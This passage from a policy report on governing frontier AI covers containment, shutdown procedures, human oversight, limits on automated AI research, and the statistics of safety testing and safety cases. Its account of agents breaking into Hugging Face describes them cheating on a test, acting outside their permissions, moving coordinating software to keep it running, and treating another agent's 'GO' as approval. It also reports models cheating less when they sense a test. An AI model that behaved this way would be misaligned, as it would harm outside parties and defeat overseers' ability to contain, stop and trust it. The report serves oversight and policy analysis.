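Marks also fail when nobody applies them. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can usually switch off the watermarking program, and a criminal will choose a tool without one. A forger may also add a mark to a genuine photograph to discredit it. A mark is therefore fairly good evidence that AI produced something, but its absence proves nothing. A draft code of practice that the European Commission published in December 2025 asks companies to combine several techniques, because no single one is reliable. This will mainly help websites and newsrooms sort the large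 volume of AI content whose makers have no reason to hide its origin.

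## Keeping AI systems contained, stoppable and under human direction

Filters and access checks deal with people who misuse a model. A model can also do harm that nobody asked for, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026 when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing company. Containment means keeping an AI system within the computers, networks and permissions that its developer has given it. Before the incident, containment was mostly a concern for researchers, but by December California's legislators were writing bills about it.

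### The Hugging Face incident

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test of how well several models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see their full abilities. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck began looking for answers on other companies' computers, and the controls that should have kept them off the internet failed. An unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for most of what the agents did, with many copies of it working on the test as separate agents.

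The agents broke into Hugging Face over the weekend of 11 and 12 July and ran code on dozens of its servers. A lawyer told Newsweek there were hundreds of agents. From 13 July they also attacked OpenAI's own research systems. A security alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to investigate and begin shutting down the test.

By then, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was behind it (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). It told the public on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its models to the attack, and it admitted responsibility the next day. Hugging Face then published a 23-page report, described in Fortune (2026), and OpenAI published its full technical account on 26 August. The AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research released the results of their own investigation the same day. It is unclear whether any state law required OpenAI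 to report the attack.

The damage was small. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to several credentials and "a limited set of internal datasets", but no tampering with the models that the public downloads. OpenAI adds that its agents copied some private test data into a public dataset. The incident caused more disruption at OpenAI, which restricted access to the research model's weights and paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. At the end of August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

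Newspapers called the agents "rogue", but experts disagreed about whether the word was accurate. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, rejected it in an interview for *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), because he thought the system had done what OpenAI asked, though it cheated to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, thought the word fitted because the behaviour went far beyond what OpenAI intended, even if the model had no malicious goals.

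Both men spoke in July, and the details OpenAI published in August support Hobbhahn's view. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking another company was "arguably unauthorized" but continued. Many already had the answer to their task but kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed the test would also check how they had found it. Others set their task aside to collect access that might be useful to the group. A few refused to take part. Woodward is still right that the attack began as cheating on a test, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests a plan to harm anyone.

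A drafter can avoid the argument by writing a duty that applies whenever a model acts outside its permissions. An inspector could check compliance by comparing the permissions the model had with the actions it took, and would not need to establish its intent, which is not possible. Such a duty would have covered the July attack under either interpretation.

### What proponents would require

The attack was one of several such failures. On 20 July, the day before admitting its role, OpenAI disclosed that it had shut down another internal system that had left its test environment. Booth also reports that Anthropic disclosed in April that a copy of its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access, which the company discovered when the model emailed a researcher having lunch in a park. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026)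 refers to dozens of recent cases in which models escaped from tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

Proponents' first demand is real isolation. Developers usually test models in a "sandbox", a software environment meant to be sealed off from everything else. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has audited nuclear plants, told Booth that sandboxes are notoriously insecure and that nuclear operators often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet instead. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, also thought that OpenAI should probably have disconnected its test. Disconnection slows research because staff have to bring in all outside software by hand. It would be excessive for a model that drafts emails, but it is reasonable for a test that asks a model with reduced safeguards to break into computers.

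Least privilege limits the damage when isolation fails. In a test environment, it means giving each agent its own login, which grants access only to what the current task requires and expires when the task ends.

Activity logs let staff see what agents are doing only if a person or program reads them. OpenAI already monitored many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the test that went wrong. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This estimate may overstate how well the system would detect a different attack, because OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this one. The company now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing.

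Limits on internal use would extend protection to the period before release. Booth noted in July that no law governed the security of models that companies use in-house. SB 53 makes large developers report on the risks of internal use but does not require containment. AB 1 would go further by requiring a risk assessment before internal use. OpenAI's own figures support strict rules at this stage. In a later experiment, its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise the surrounding systems when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. A law could make those protections the default for internal use too. Tests that measure what a model could do if someone removed its safeguards have to run without these protections, so they should require stronger isolation.

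Proponents also want named people to have the authority to stop a system. An OpenAI team noticed an agent with forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July did not understand how serious the problem was. They repaired the damaged system and restarted the tests. If one named person had been responsible for receiving such warnings and allowed to stop the tests without asking anyone, the attack might not have happened.

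None of this guarantees containment. An OpenAI employee told Booth that "it's impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, agrees that developers need stronger containment but wants society to prepare for a time when even the best practices are not good enough. Developers therefore also need a way to stop a system that has escaped, and need to have practised using it.

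### Shutdown as an engineering task

A frontier model runs as thousands of copies in several data centres, some of which belong to other companies. LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) calls California's proposed shutdown power a "kill switch", though the term suggests a single button. The drafter of such a power has to list what must stop, because each part stops in a different way.

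| What must stop | How the developer stops it | What may keep going | What a drill should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run | Halt the job and lock the saved copies of the weights | An automatic restart from the last saved copy | The run stays down until an authorised person restarts it |
| Internal copies | End every test, coding job and research agent that uses the model | Copies on a system missing from the developer's list | A test agent that the inspector has placed on each system goes silent |
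| The public service | Refuse new requests and cancel unfinished ones, including at cloud partners | Long tasks that customers started earlier | Test accounts in every region stop getting answers |
| Logins and programs left elsewhere | Cancel the logins and warn the owners of the affected computers | Programs on other companies' servers | A planted login stops working |
| Published weights | Impossible | Every downloaded copy | No drill can help |

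The fourth row is easy to overlook. When OpenAI stops a model, a program the model has already placed on someone else's server can keep running. Booth reports that the agents in the July attack kept moving their coordinating software between online services to keep it running. A shutdown plan therefore needs a list of outside companies to call and staff who can tell them what to look for.

Any trained duty officer should be able to order a shutdown alone, without fear of punishment for a false alarm. If only the chief executive can stop a model, the company has no working shutdown when the chief executive is unavailable. Restarting the model should require approval from a second person who has no deadline to meet. OpenAI says it is writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. A law could require every AI company to divide authority this way and to file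 the names of the people responsible with the regulator. Whether the state can also order a shutdown is a separate question of legal authority.

The time that a shutdown takes has three parts:

time to stop = time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out

For the second part, OpenAI's own rules require staff to pause the activity after the most serious alerts if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In July the first part was by far the longest. The agents were in Hugging Face's systems by 11 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to them came eight days later, on 19 July. That was almost eight weeks after the late-May warning. A statute that gave a developer one hour to carry out a shutdown order would have made little difference to either delay. The deadline should start when the first warning sign appears in the developer's records, which would also give the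 developer a reason to read them.

Fast decisions lead to false alarms, and staff who get too many learn to ignore them. In 2006, Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed research on hospital prescribing software and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. A regulator should therefore ask how many alerts the duty officer receives in a week and what share were real.

Stopping a public AI service can also hurt people. If a hospital uses a model to sort urgent messages, a sudden shutdown delays care. Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June gave customers little time to find a replacement. A developer can reduce the harm by preparing partial measures, such as cutting off the model's internet access, ending only long agent tasks, or sending requests to an older model. The developer should know which customers provide essential services and check that each has a fallback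 that does not depend on the same model.

Security teams can also depend on AI models. Hugging Face detected and analysed the July attack largely with AI, and OpenAI is investing in models that test its defences continuously. If a developer's defences run on the model it has to shut down, the shutdown disables them when the developer needs them. These defences should run on a different model or work without one.

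In a useful drill, the inspector picks the time and doesn't warn the staff. She places harmless test agents on several systems, including one at a cloud partner, and sends the duty officer a realistic alert. She then measures the time until the last test agent stops. She should compare the developer's records with independent ones, such as the cloud provider's bill or the data centre's power use, because a system missing from the developer's list will also be missing from its report. Modern data centres automatically restart failed jobs, so she should also check several hours later that none of the agents has restarted.

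One successful drill is weak evidence that a shutdown procedure is reliable. A procedure that works only 80% of the time would pass four quarterly drills in a row about 41% of the time, but 12 monthly drills only 7% of the time. Monthly drills are practical for training runs and internal copies. Switching off a public service every month would annoy millions of customers, so a developer could rehearse in one region at a time and move customers there to an older model. Because the test agents do not resist, even frequent drills do not show whether a shutdown would work against a model that does. A stricter drill would have a team of human hackers play a model that is trying to keep a copy running.

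### Why published weights have no off switch

A shutdown order cannot stop a model whose weights have been downloaded, because the user can run it without sending requests to the developer and can disconnect the computer from the internet. Any off switch would have to be in the software that runs the weights, since the weights are only numbers, and the user could replace that software.

The shutdown duty in California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, covered only models that the developer controlled, as did the duty to report incidents involving modified versions. The bill would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to check customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. Running a downloaded model takes far less computing power, so these checks would have missed most people who used one.

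### Three texts on human control

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, California's proposals and Microsoft's draft code of conduct all provide for human control, but each assigns it to different people.

| | Article 14 of the AI Act | California's recommendations and AB 1 | Microsoft's draft code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | High-risk systems, such as recruitment software | Models of frontier developers | Microsoft's own models |
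| Main duty | Design the system so that people can oversee, override and halt it | Assess risks before internal use; follow verified containment procedures | The model must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than get round a rule |
| Who can stop the system | The person overseeing its use | The developer and, in an emergency, the state | Authorised people |
| Status in December 2026 | Law, applying from December 2027 or August 2028 | Proposals | Draft, not yet used in training |

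Article 14 is the most specific about what an overseer must be able to do. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and ignore or reverse a result. There must also be "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts the system in a safe state. The safe state matters because stopping a robot arm while it holds a heavy load may be more dangerous than letting it finish. But the article concerns an employer or hospital that uses a finished product. It would not have applied to OpenAI's test, because the model was unreleased and had no customers.

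California took a long time to arrive at its proposals for that stage. Critics of SB 1047 objected to its shutdown duty, among other things (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A July 2025 version of SB 53 required developers only to disclose whether they could shut a model down, according to the California Assembly. ARI complains that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use. After the summer's incidents, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft safety rules that included the shutdown idea he had vetoed in SB 1047 (Kuang, 2026). The November recommendations call for "verified" containment procedures, which implies that someone other than the developer checks them. AB 1 would let the state's Office of Emergency Services issue orders to contain an incident, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan.

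Microsoft's draft code is instead meant to shape how the model itself behaves. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that the code ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The July agents did the opposite, trying ever riskier methods instead of giving up on tasks they could not solve. Similarly, OpenAI now rewards models in training for stopping safely when a task is impossible.

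A model that accepts shutdown makes drills more realistic and emergencies easier to handle. However, training cannot guarantee that a model will accept shutdown, and a company can rewrite its own code. A law should treat good behaviour as an extra safeguard and require shutdown procedures that work even if the model does not cooperate.

### Overseers who approve by habit

Human oversight is worth little if the overseer approves everything. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but awareness alone rarely prevents it. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the employee supposed to be watching the road looked at her phone. Uber had earlier removed the second employee from its test cars. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the employee's inattention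 but also criticised Uber for doing too little about "automation complacency", the loss of attention that sets in when a machine nearly always works correctly.

Workload makes the problem worse. If a team of AI agents asks for 600 approvals during an eight-hour shift, the overseer has 48 seconds for each, even with no breaks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face carried out thousands of actions in a weekend, so nobody could have judged them one by one.

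Approval can also come from the wrong source. During the July attack, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO", and the first treated this as permission. An approval rule should therefore require proof that an identified person gave the approval.

These examples are strong evidence against rules that depend on a person approving each step, but weaker evidence against human oversight in general, because drafters can design the work so that people stay attentive. Agents could act freely within narrow permissions and ask for approval only before steps that are hard to reverse, such as deleting data or contacting an outside system. For certain remote biometric identifications, the AI Act requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This helps only if the second person doesn't see the first one's answer.

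An inspector can also measure how often overseers approve requests without reading them, by slipping requests that clearly break the rules in among the real ones. If an overseer approves half of these, the signed approvals don't amount to oversight. The inspector should also check how often overseers refuse requests. An overseer who hasn't refused one in a year is more likely to have stopped reading them, or to fear being blamed for delays, than to be watching a perfect system.

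### Limits on automated AI research

People also lose control of AI development if AI systems do most of the research. Models that no one yet understands could help design their successors. Newsom's recommendations warn that this loop could cause more frequent dangerous incidents and leave people unable to see or control how AI develops. Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* records that in September the sponsors of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois asked companies for an independently verified agreement to slow down. By December California's legislators were trying to slow development by law.

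SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on 7 December with support from the state's attorney general. Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill and advised one of its co-sponsors, describe in detail the three kinds of limit it contains.

The first is a cap on the share of a company's computing that may go to frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill leaves the percentage blank for now. If the cap were 40%, a company using 60 of its 100 units of computing for research would have to cut that to 40. But if it doubled its computing to 200 units the next year, it could use 80 for research, more than before the law. Such a cap slows a company with a fixed amount of computing, but it lets one with many paying customers do more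 research than an equally capable rival with few. Mowshowitz reports that an OpenAI employee who likes other parts of the bill has doubts about this kind of cap.

The second limit is a waiting period. For a set time after a model's weights last changed, the company could not use it to automate frontier research, but could train it further, test it, sell access to it, or use it for safety and security. The bill doesn't yet give the length of this wait either. In his November plan for a federal law, Amodei suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic now voluntarily waits 14 days. If a company finishes a new model every 90 days, the newest one available to its researchers is on average 45 days old without a wait and 105 days old with a 60-day wait.

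The cap and the waiting period would start on 1 April 2027. From July, the Office of Emergency Services could add the third kind, which CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) calls "speed limits". The office could restrict the rate of progress in other ways or require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing to safety. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Companies would also publish monthly reports on their models' capabilities, their computing use, and how much their employees think AI speeds up their work.

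Even the bill's supporters see large gaps in it. The cap and the wait apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Lifland and colleagues believe that a new model below that line may already be better at research than the older, larger models a company could still use during the wait of several months. A company could obey the law and hardly slow down. It could also count operations in whichever way makes its research share look smallest. Start-ups could buy access to a new model during the waiting period, use it for AI research, and pass the results back to its developer. Independent checks of the monthly reports would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator could not audit companies itself in the meantime.

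Lifland and colleagues would remove the exemption for smaller models. That would close the largest gap but make the rule harder to enforce, because a developer runs many small models. The wording about research is also hard to apply. If an engineer asks a new model to fix a bug in the training software, it is unclear whether the fix would "materially improve" the training process. A company's lawyers and the attorney general could disagree about thousands of such cases.

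Other critics think the limits would do harm even if they worked. They say slower research would delay useful products and may let Chinese developers catch up, a concern that applies especially to a law that binds companies in a single state. Supporters reply that time is short. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to outperform human AI researchers some time in 2027, and hope that SB 27 might gain "quite optimistically, a year or so". The forecast is uncertain, and it also counts against the bill, because limits that start in April 2027 may come too late to matter. Mowshowitz would not have supported such a bill a year ago because he feared officials would apply it badly, but he now thinks doing nothing is the greater risk.

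KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes another package from the same day that would go further, with a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and a requirement for emergency shutdown plans. A moratorium avoids having to choose percentages, but it still needs a definition of self-improvement. A broad definition would cover ordinary work at leading companies, where AI already writes most of the code, while one limited to research without any human involvement would let a company continue by having one person approve each step out of habit.

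The waiting period is the easiest of these limits to check, because the developer's records show when the weights last changed and which models its research agents used. It also has a clear purpose if outsiders examine the model during that time. Leaving a model unused for 60 days does not by itself make it safer, so the statute should list the examinations that must be finished before the waiting period can end.

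## What tests and safety cases can prove

Examiners who get a model for 60 days can sometimes show that it is dangerous, because a few successful attacks are enough evidence. Showing that it is safe is much harder, since they have to rule out failures that nobody has seen yet. A rule that makes release depend on tests should therefore specify how examiners work and what conclusions their results can support.

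### Testing for a dangerous capability

A useful test starts from a specific threat, such as someone with access to a small company's network using the model to take over that network. Testers know what to build for that threat, whereas "Can the model hack?" is too vague. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a British government test of roughly this threat in April 2026.

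The next step is to choose tasks that resemble the threat. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, but each puzzle tests one skill, and a real attacker has to combine many. The institute therefore built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps.

Testers must also give the model good tools and enough computing power, or they will underestimate what it can do. The institute allowed 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Its performance was still improving at the token limit, so these figures are a minimum for its ability.

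A human baseline shows how much the model adds. The institute estimated that the attack would take about 20 hours of human work, but did not measure this.

Finally, somebody has to decide in advance which result triggers safeguards. The institute's report sets no trigger, but developers' own policies do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 places the model above the company's threshold for known biological and chemical weapons but, "with some uncertainty", below the higher threshold for new ones. For AI research, the company uses a numerical threshold, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. A number is easier to check than the wording of the weapons thresholds, but the company still does the measuring itself.

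Triggers based on a particular test can go out of date quickly. The AI Security Institute built harder networks after April, and by 1 December two OpenAI models had solved the hardest one in every completed run, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test is therefore strong evidence that the model can attack an unwatched network, but much weaker evidence about how it would fare against a company whose staff would notice and respond.

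### A trial with 153 novices

Biological threats are harder to simulate on a computer, because laboratory work takes manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. In one group, 76 people could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen biology questions.

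For eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone in four-hour sessions on five tasks that model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They made a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Staff gave them goals but no protocols, and the people judging the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

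| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the one for growing cells came close. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps that were tracked. The researchers combined all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI makes success less likely) to 2.62.

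The trial does not rule out that AI helps novices. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants may also have used the models poorly. Four in ten never uploaded a photograph of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

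Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, later analysed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found another explanation. They looked at the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right fragments before doing any laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but many had also requested wrong ones and then used them. Only 29 went into their final attempt with the right fragments and method, and 12 of them succeeded, which is 41% of the 29 but only 21% of the 56. The models often gave wrong advice, so lack of manual skill was probably not the only obstacle. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes.

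The trial is therefore good evidence about the models of mid-2025 but weak evidence about today's models. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was still running, and the results appeared six months after the trial ended.

### When to test

An eight-week trial takes longer than the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice recommends for outside evaluators, so developers will have to rely on quick tests just before release and run slow ones earlier, on a previous model or an unfinished version. Tests at each stage of a model's development and use also miss different problems.

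| When | What testers can examine | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The developer's plans and security, and results from earlier or smaller models | Abilities that no earlier model had |
| Before internal use | The trained model, usually with few safeguards | Abilities from later training, and what many copies do together over weeks |
| Before release | The nearly finished model, with and without its safeguards | Attacks that users invent later, and tools that customers connect |
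| After updates | The changed model, filters or instructions | Gradual changes between reviews, and changes that the developer doesn't count as an update |

Tests run before an AI system is used internally are the easiest to neglect, because no customer is waiting for the results. They are also the most dangerous to run, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

Testing after updates matters because a new version can lose a safeguard, as SecureBio found with GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that each finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. Under such a rule, a developer that gave its model internet access could no longer rely on tests done without it.

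### How many clean tests are enough

Even a perfect test record leaves some doubt, and statistics can show how much. If a safeguard fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually reject any value of *p* that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains satisfies:

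(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

Under the statistical "rule of three", after 1,000 tests without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the safeguard fails less than about 1 time in 333. To show that it fails less than 1 time in 12,000, the limit in the earlier risk budget, they need about 36,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, they need about 57,000 in total.

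A safe product can also fail such a test. A safeguard that fails 1 time in 120,000 fails a tenth as often as the limit allows, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 36,000 tests. A regulator should therefore let developers continue testing after a failure, as long as they count every test, including those before the failure.

Software can send 36,000 prompts in a day, but an expert who spent five minutes on each answer would need 3,000 hours to judge them all. Software can recognise plain refusals, which leaves the expert with the doubtful cases.

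Demonstrating danger takes far fewer tests. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, which by the same reasoning means that it succeeds at least 78% of the time under those conditions.

### Why attackers break the calculation

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and resemble what the safeguard will face in use. Sending 36,000 rewordings of the same request violates the first assumption, because a filter that catches one will probably catch most of the others.

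Attackers violate the second assumption by choosing their inputs. If a filter lets through 10 of a million possible phrasings of a dangerous request, it fails an average of 1 in 100,000 random tests and has a 70% chance of passing 36,000 tests without a failure. But an attacker keeps searching until one phrasing works and can then reuse it, so the filter fails every time.

Testers therefore have to search as attackers do, and report how much skill, time and money they needed to succeed. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, reported that the time needed to break one kind of safeguard had risen from 10 minutes to over seven hours. A result in hours is more informative about determined attackers than a percentage, but converting it into a yearly risk requires guessing how many people would make that effort. A requirement could sensibly include both random tests to measure ordinary use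 and a timed attack to measure resistance.

### Weak effort, leaked tests and models that recognise them

A developer that wants a low score on a dangerous capability can get one by giving the model few tools, little time or only a handful of attempts. Inspectors should ask for the test's limit on computing power and check whether scores were still rising when the model reached it, as they were for Mythos Preview.

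Test questions can also leak into a model's training data. A leak makes the model look more able than it is on a capability test, and safer than it is on a safety test, because it may have learned to refuse only those exact prompts. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 transparency index that found no major developer adequately disclosed the overlap between training and test data. Testers can reduce the problem by keeping their questions secret and writing new ones for each model.

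Models are harder to test when they recognise that they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that this had become more common and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, described a small experiment later that year. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task that tempted it to do so, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The researcher did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative. If the pattern holds more widely, a model could cheat about a fifth as often in an obvious test as it would in use.

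Anthropic looks for this problem by examining its models' internal activity during safety audits. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for offering little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. The criticism is fair, because a regulator can't tell from the share of affected transcripts whether the results are slightly or badly wrong. A rule could require developers to run important tests with and without hints that the model is being tested, and to report the difference. Testers can also make tests harder to distinguish from real use by building them from records of that use.

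### Results that nobody else can repeat

In most sciences, other researchers can catch mistakes by repeating an experiment. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that in AI safety, by contrast, the claims with the greatest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce. A developer may publish a pass rate for a biological weapons test but withhold the questions, the scoring rules and the reason for its threshold. This secrecy is often justified, because the questions could help an attacker.

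Their proposal, which is for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has three levels of disclosure. If publication is safe, researchers publish everything needed to repeat the test. If it isn't, they show the material to a confidential panel. If they can't do that either, they may describe the result but may not use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold or safe to release. A legislature could adopt the same principle and refuse to count evidence that no outsider has examined.

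Even with confidential access, an outside examiner can't easily repeat every test. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's judgement on new biological and chemical weapons, points out that this judgement depends on human-intensive tests. An examiner can rerun an automated test overnight, but has to find and pay the experts again to repeat a trial that used them.

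### Building a safety case

A safety case organises test results into an argument that a reviewer can attack. Suppose a company wants to sell a model with the abilities of mid-2025 and relies on the trial with 153 novices. A very small safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | For six months, selling this version online will not make novices more than twice as likely to succeed at the laboratory work for a known virus |
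| Argument | The model gives novices little help even without safeguards, and the company's filters block some of that help |
| Evidence | The trial, and 500 hours of attacks on the filters by skilled testers, who found no universal jailbreak |
| Assumptions | Real attackers resemble the participants; the model, filters and tools stay the same; novices will not find an attack that the testers missed |
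| What would defeat it | A trial showing a larger effect, a universal jailbreak, or a new version of the model |

A careful reviewer would reject this case. The trial's best estimate, an increase of 1.4 times, is within the claimed limit, but the plausible range extends beyond it to 2.62. The company could run a larger trial. It could also change "twice" to "three times", but then the regulator would see that the company was asking the public to accept a possible tripling. The assumption about attackers is also weak, because a terrorist might work for much longer than eight weeks or have help from a trained friend.

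The safety case could still hold if the company could show how much of the model's help the filters block, but the 500 hours of attacks don't show this. Some companies would add that they monitor the model and can intervene, but that argument is losing strength. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening.

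The company could have hidden these gaps more easily in a 200-page collection of test scores. The EU's Code already requires something close to a safety case, because the model report must explain why the company considers the risk acceptable. The AI Office could make such a report easier to reject by asking companies to list what would defeat their argument.

### What nuclear power and aviation have learned

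British nuclear operators need a safety case for every stage of a plant's life, from design to demolition, and they review the whole case about every ten years. Regulators spent over five years assessing the reactor design now under construction at Hinkley Point. A frontier model would be obsolete long before an assessment of that length ended.

Civil aircraft manufacturers mainly have to satisfy detailed certification rules, but Britain also uses safety cases for its military aircraft. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe, so they treated the work as paperwork and missed the most serious dangers. An AI company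 makes the same assumption if it argues that a model is safe because millions of people have used it without a catastrophe.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, so she recommends that they try to show it is unsafe. A regulator could apply her advice by having a separate team write the case against release, with the same access to the model and the same deadline. That would cost more, but it would address the main weakness of safety cases, which is that the company writing the argument wants to sell the product.

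### What mathematics can prove

A mathematical proof could in principle avoid the limits of testing, because it covers every input of a given kind, including those an attacker would choose. In 2009 Australian researchers proved that the roughly 8,700 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, behave exactly as specified. The proof took about 20 person-years. In a later American military project, hackers who already controlled part of an unmanned helicopter's computer could not get past seL4 to the flight controls.

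To help contain an AI agent, engineers could prove that the program checking its permissions never lets it contact an address outside an approved list, however clever the agent is. But a proof holds only if its assumptions do. The original seL4 proof assumed that the processor worked correctly. In 2018 researchers revealed Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in common processors that let one program read another's data. No proof about software alone could have ruled them out. A proof about the permission program also wouldn't stop an employee from adding the wrong address to the list.

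Proving something about the model itself is much harder. In 2017, researchers at Stanford University proved several properties of small neural networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. One was that a network would not tell a pilot that no action was needed when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching. Each network had 300 artificial neurons, while a frontier model can have hundreds of billions of weights.

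The researchers could also describe the danger exactly, in distances, speeds and angles. Nobody has a formula for "meaningful help with a biological weapon", so there is no exact statement to prove. AI systems can now write long proofs that a computer checks, which removes much of the labour that made seL4 expensive, but people still have to decide what to prove. Taylor and colleagues report that, as of December 2026, developers cannot yet guarantee that their AI agents will always behave as intended. A law could reasonably require proofs for the small programs that enforce permissions and protect the weights, but no developer could comply with a requirement to prove that the model itself is safe.

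## Who checks: auditors, embedded evaluators and government testers

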